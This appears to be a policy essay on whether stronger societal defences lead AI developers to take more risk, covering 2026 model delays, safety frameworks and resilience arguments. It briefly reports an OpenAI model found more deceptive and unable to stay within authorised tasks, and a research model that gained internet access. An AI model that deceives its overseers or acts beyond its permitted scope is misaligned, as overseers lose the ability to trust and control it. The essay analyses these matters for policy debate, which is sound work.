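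OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

The November release of GPT-6.2 Astra best fits the critics' argument. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk and released it anyway, while also spending heavily on help for defenders. A limited search found no statement in which OpenAI justified the release by pointing to stronger public defences, though the spending may have made the release easier to accept. The UK AI Security Institute's network test soon showed how weak even good defences could be against the model with its safeguards off.

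In its November account of its procedures, OpenAI puts more weight on safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and on reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI released both models rated Critical, including the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, so alignment tests seem to have been a bigger obstacle to release than cyber danger.

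### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. It would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

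Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half its lead. The delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer choosing to risk a smaller lead, which is what we would expect if societal resilience lowered the stakes of the race. But Amodei didn't say that better outside defences had made losing less frightening.

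Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the announcement, suggested a different reason why Anthropic could wait. He thought that American companies had made their models harder to copy, so Chinese companies were falling behind and Anthropic worried less about them catching up. This is a guess, but if he is right, the fear of losing fell because the American lead had grown, not because of resilience.

The six-week delay may also set AI back by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thought was slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run but hasn't stopped the research that makes later models better. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller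 experiments continue, and that Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's promises. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimated that if a developer kept to such a wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. Nobody has yet observed the effect of such a wait, and Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain.

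Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was presenting the normal gap between rounds as a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports some evidence against this. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, which is expensive and hard to reverse quickly. But the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost it much.

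Anthropic made a separate decision to halt general releases because it wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that everyone could use Fable 5.2 because its safeguards were strong. Filters that were good enough for that model were apparently not good enough for its successors. Anthropic assessed its own filters in both decisions, and did not give the state of society's defences as the reason for either.

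### Several things changed at once

Neither prediction has had a fair test. Both concern how developers behave when society becomes better protected, and it isn't clear that this happened during 2026. Defenders found and fixed many more flaws than before, but attackers' tools also improved, and the best models became able to break into networks that had recently been secure.

The American government also intervened. The June order made Anthropic turn off two of its models, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A company that expects officials to block a dangerous release has a reason to be careful that is unrelated to resilience or rivals. Anthropic had also just gone public, and faced protests and criticism from safety researchers, some of whom had left the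 company.

These decisions come from only two companies, which chose what to announce. A company that delays a model for safety has good reason to publicize it, while one that sped up because society seemed safer would have little reason to say so. The companies' stated reasons are therefore better evidence of what they consider respectable than of everything that influenced them.

The pauses support one step in the critics' reasoning. Developers slowed down when escapes and misuse looked more dangerous, so the harm they expect from accidents seems to affect their choices. Critics infer that developers would speed up if accidents looked less dangerous. That is plausible, but people may respond more strongly to a frightening break-in than to gradual improvements in water companies' security.

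### What safety frameworks allow

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will require as their models become more dangerous. Some versions have explicitly let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

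A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar exception. It let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to create a serious danger anyway, because Anthropic's own model would add little to that danger. The company would meanwhile press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. *TIME* reported that the company saw little value in stopping alone while its competitors continued.

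Clauses that let a developer relax its safety rules after a rival releases a dangerous model are reasonable for one company but risky for the industry. Once a careless developer has released such a model, a careful one prevents little harm by withholding a similar model. But each company that relaxes its rules gives the next one a reason to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits this, but the most careless company can still influence how far the others relax their rules.

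A rival's release can lower the measured risk of a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it described the danger as help with causing serious harm that attackers couldn't get from other sources. By that measure, a developer's model becomes less dangerous to release once a rival's open-weight model offers attackers the same help, even though society has become less safe.

Outside defences have a smaller and less direct place in these rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only severe harms that would be immediate or that nobody could feasibly repair, so better ways of repairing harm could, in principle, remove a danger from the framework. OpenAI did remove persuasion, but it didn't argue that voters had become harder to manipulate. It moved the subject to its policies on how people may use its models.

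Safety cases give developers more room to count outside defences. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, and it now uses safety cases. If it counted stronger defences in a safety case, it could be right about the total danger and still be doing what critics predict. The important question would be whether those defences worked against the model it was about to release.

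### Using the time that limits on spread can buy

Some policy researchers accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and want societies to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, set out this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a capability usually spends a lot of money and computing power, but within months or years others can match it with far less. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't keep a capability rare forever, but can use the buffer to build defences before it becomes common.

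Anthropic's staged release of Mythos fits this idea well. But the buffer it gave defenders was short, and the company's October admission suggests that defenders hadn't finished using it.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly that the spread of AI is harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons. They say that limits worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, the basic techniques are well known, and publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones at most. To keep dangerous AI rare, governments would have to license open-weight models, restrict access to commercial ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan think that these measures would greatly restrict liberty and that the protection could collapse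 after a single breakthrough that made training cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences that don't depend on a single barrier. Their example is older software that finds security flaws automatically, which has been better than people at some searches for years. These tools were free to anyone, including criminals, but defenders used them to secure their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could take down major websites, and they expect some of this again. They also support mild restrictions, such as testing before release, if these give defenders more time.

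Critics of resilience fear that protection makes people careless, as levees can. Kapoor and Narayanan fear instead that governments relying on restrictions will neglect their defences and suffer more damage when the restrictions fail. Both could happen, since a government that restricts models might neglect to protect its hospitals, and one that has protected them might become careless about models.

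### Resilience as a substitute for restraint

One objection to this position is that it gives developers an excuse to resist limits. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies. A company that wants to avoid limits could use the same argument to urge governments to spend public money on defences instead of slowing it down. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that American governments have done little for resilience because it needs laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. A government could therefore reject restraint in favour of resilience, then fail to provide resilience, and leave its people without either.

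Kapoor and Narayanan anticipate part of this, warning that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective action against AI companies. Their warning supports investing early in defences, but it doesn't show that defences could replace restraint.

The case for resilience is strongest as an argument against trying to keep an existing capability rare. It doesn't settle how fast the leading companies should create new ones. Slower development gives defenders more time to respond to each capability, and the benefit builds up over time. Suppose defenders need six months for each new capability and handle them one at a time. If one appears every four months, they have dealt with only four out of six after two years. If one appears every eight months, they have dealt with all three. Slower development can therefore make resilience more effective, even if every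 capability eventually spreads.

Some dangers also arise before a model spreads. OpenAI's research model gained internet access while only OpenAI had it, when no adaptation buffer would have helped. Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter. Someone who accepts his estimate can still support air filters and patched software, but not as an alternative to slowing down.

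So far, the two companies that have held models back have also spent heavily on defence, so funding defence hasn't prevented them from holding models back. OpenAI's cyber action plan listed five aims, including wider access to defensive tools, tighter security around its strongest cyber capabilities and better coordination with government. None of the five was to slow development. Its October governance proposals combined help for defenders with pacing at the frontier. The addition of pacing suggests that OpenAI had become more worried about AI, and there is little reason to think that its work on defence had reassured it.

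Altman gave the clearest reason for combining slower development with stronger defences. After the Hugging Face incident he said, according to Axios, that OpenAI might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". This implies that a company should slow down while defences are weak, but also that it could speed up again once society had hardened. Altman was arguing for caution, but his remark is compatible with the critics' prediction. Whether going faster would then be reckless depends on how well the defences worked and who checked them. Neither Altman in this remark nor Anthropic in its admission about cyber risk specified how much protection would be enough, which leaves that judgement to the companies that want to release the models.
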